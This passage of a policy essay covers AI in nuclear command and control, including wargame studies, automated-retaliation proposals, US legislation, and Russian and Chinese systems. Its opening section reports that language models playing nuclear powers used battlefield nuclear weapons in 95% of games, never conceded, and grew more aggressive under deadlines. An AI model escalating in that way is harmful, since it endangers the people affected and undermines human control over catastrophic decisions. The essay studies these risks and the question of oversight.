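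That experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results. Planners should therefore be wary of using a model to predict how a particular foreign leader would react.

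Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

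With only 21 games, the true rate of nuclear use under Payne's rules could be as low as about 76%, which is still very high. But this rate is not a forecast for real crises. The models faced no real consequences and may have identified the scenario as a game, and different instructions or newer models might produce different results.

The experiments do show that a model has its own tendencies in a crisis, and that small changes in the setting can alter them. This supports Peters's proposal in peacetime, when analysts can run several models, compare them with human players and argue about the differences. But it is also a reason not to give the same tool to a president with ten minutes to decide, particularly since a deadline changed one model's play so much.

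### How far to go

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the best-known proposal to automate the response to an attack in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argue that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and send an order. An enemy who believed this might be tempted to strike first. They suggest an AI-based system, with responses chosen in advance, that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" faster than people can.

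They are right that decision time is shrinking, and that an enemy's belief about American retaliation matters as much as the retaliation. But their proposal depends on a machine learning component recognizing a kind of attack it has no real examples of, and a single false alarm could be catastrophic. At one false alarm every 2.7 years, an automatic system would be expected to start a war by mistake within a president's first term. Submarines at sea also make speed less important, because they can retaliate after an attack. If the weak point is the link to the submarines, the Pentagon can strengthen that link, and is already buying new relay aircraft.

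US Strategic Command takes a more moderate position. In March 2025 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. He promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. That promise leaves open how much the person would do. An officer who has 90 seconds to approve a model's assessment, and no other source of information, is in the loop but can contribute little.

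Faster analysis could give people more time to think if the military chose to use the saved time for that. Suppose AI cuts the time officers need to assess a warning from six minutes to three. The president could have the other three minutes for discussion. But commanders might instead come to expect an answer three minutes sooner, and then nobody would gain any time to think. For much the same reason, Hays recommends that modernization put resilience ahead of speed.

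Outsiders disagree about how far the Pentagon has already gone in adding AI to NC3. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that it is already integrating advanced AI. They cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the government's nuclear weapons laboratories, but that work is research and risk assessment, not the operation of a warning system. They also expect a new naval data link to include AI, though its manufacturer doesn't mention any.

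In 2024, Scharre and Depp warned of the risks of nuclear AI but also saw opportunities. In June 2026 they concluded that it was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work. Their account fits the public evidence better, though secret programmes could prove either side wrong.

Arms-control critics worry more that people will trust a machine's assessments than that a machine will launch missiles. Agahi accepts that AI could reduce false alarms and detect faulty sensors, but she warns against acting on its assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. She cites the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to help identify targets, and the strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 150 people. Conventional targeting differs from nuclear warning, and militaries bombed the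 wrong buildings long before they used AI. Still, planners in that war usually had far longer to check a target than a president would have to check a warning of nuclear attack.

### Laws and promises

In current American law, Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025 sets a general policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but no test that a component must pass. It provides that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and mentions the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

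In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter rule in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would not prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. A ban on automated launch decisions also does not cover a machine-learning component that generates a false warning to the president that an attack has begun.

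The draft's broader rules for military AI might do more to prevent such errors. They would require a way for people to intervene, records of how a system selected its targets, and tests against enemies who adapt. They would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which would help investigators learn how often opacity causes trouble. But the Pentagon office that would oversee the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

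By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, so the proposed ban was not yet law.

International commitments are also narrow. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first public agreement with the United States on this, and Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. But its wording is narrower than the 2022 promise, so a country could let a machine assess the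 warning, choose the options and recommend one, and still claim that a human made the decision.

No treaty requires a human in the loop, and the phrase is in dispute. In its reply to a 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, the United States objected that the phrase obscures how such weapons work, since many systems already in common use need very little human involvement. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which called for human control over nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it. Such resolutions do not bind countries, and a binding promise would be difficult to verify because satellites, which can count missile silos, can't show whether an officer is free to reject a computer's advice.

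### Russia and China

Russia has the closest thing to an automated response. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union completed a system called Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand. As David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and officers in a deep underground bunker lost contact with the leadership, the officers could launch rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The US Air Force also developed a rocket for broadcasting such orders, in the 1960s. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed. Nobody outside the Russian government knows how much it has changed or whether it uses machine learning.

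Perimeter was more cautious than its nickname suggests. It responded only to nuclear explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a radar echo, and people had to take the last step. It may have made an early launch less likely, because Soviet leaders who trusted it had less reason to act on a doubtful warning. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal uses the same nickname, but a system that responded to warnings before any explosion would be considerably more dangerous.

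China has a simpler NC3 system and, according to Saltini and colleagues, can adopt new technology quickly because it doesn't have to fit the technology around Cold War equipment. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military describe new warning satellites and radars and a move towards launching on warning. If that is right, China will increasingly face the same base-rate problem, with less experience of false alarms than the United States or Russia. There is little public evidence on whether China uses machine learning to assess warnings.

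The countries' risks also add up. If the United States, Russia and China each had a component that produced a false alarm every 2.7 years, there would be one somewhere about every eleven months. One country's response could then alarm another. If American bombers took off because of a false warning, a Chinese or Russian model might correctly detect American preparations for war. Hays wants governments to plan for such interactions between opaque systems. Hotlines and advance notice of missile tests can help if the information reaches the people watching the screens. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian nuclear alert even though Norway had told Moscow about the launch.
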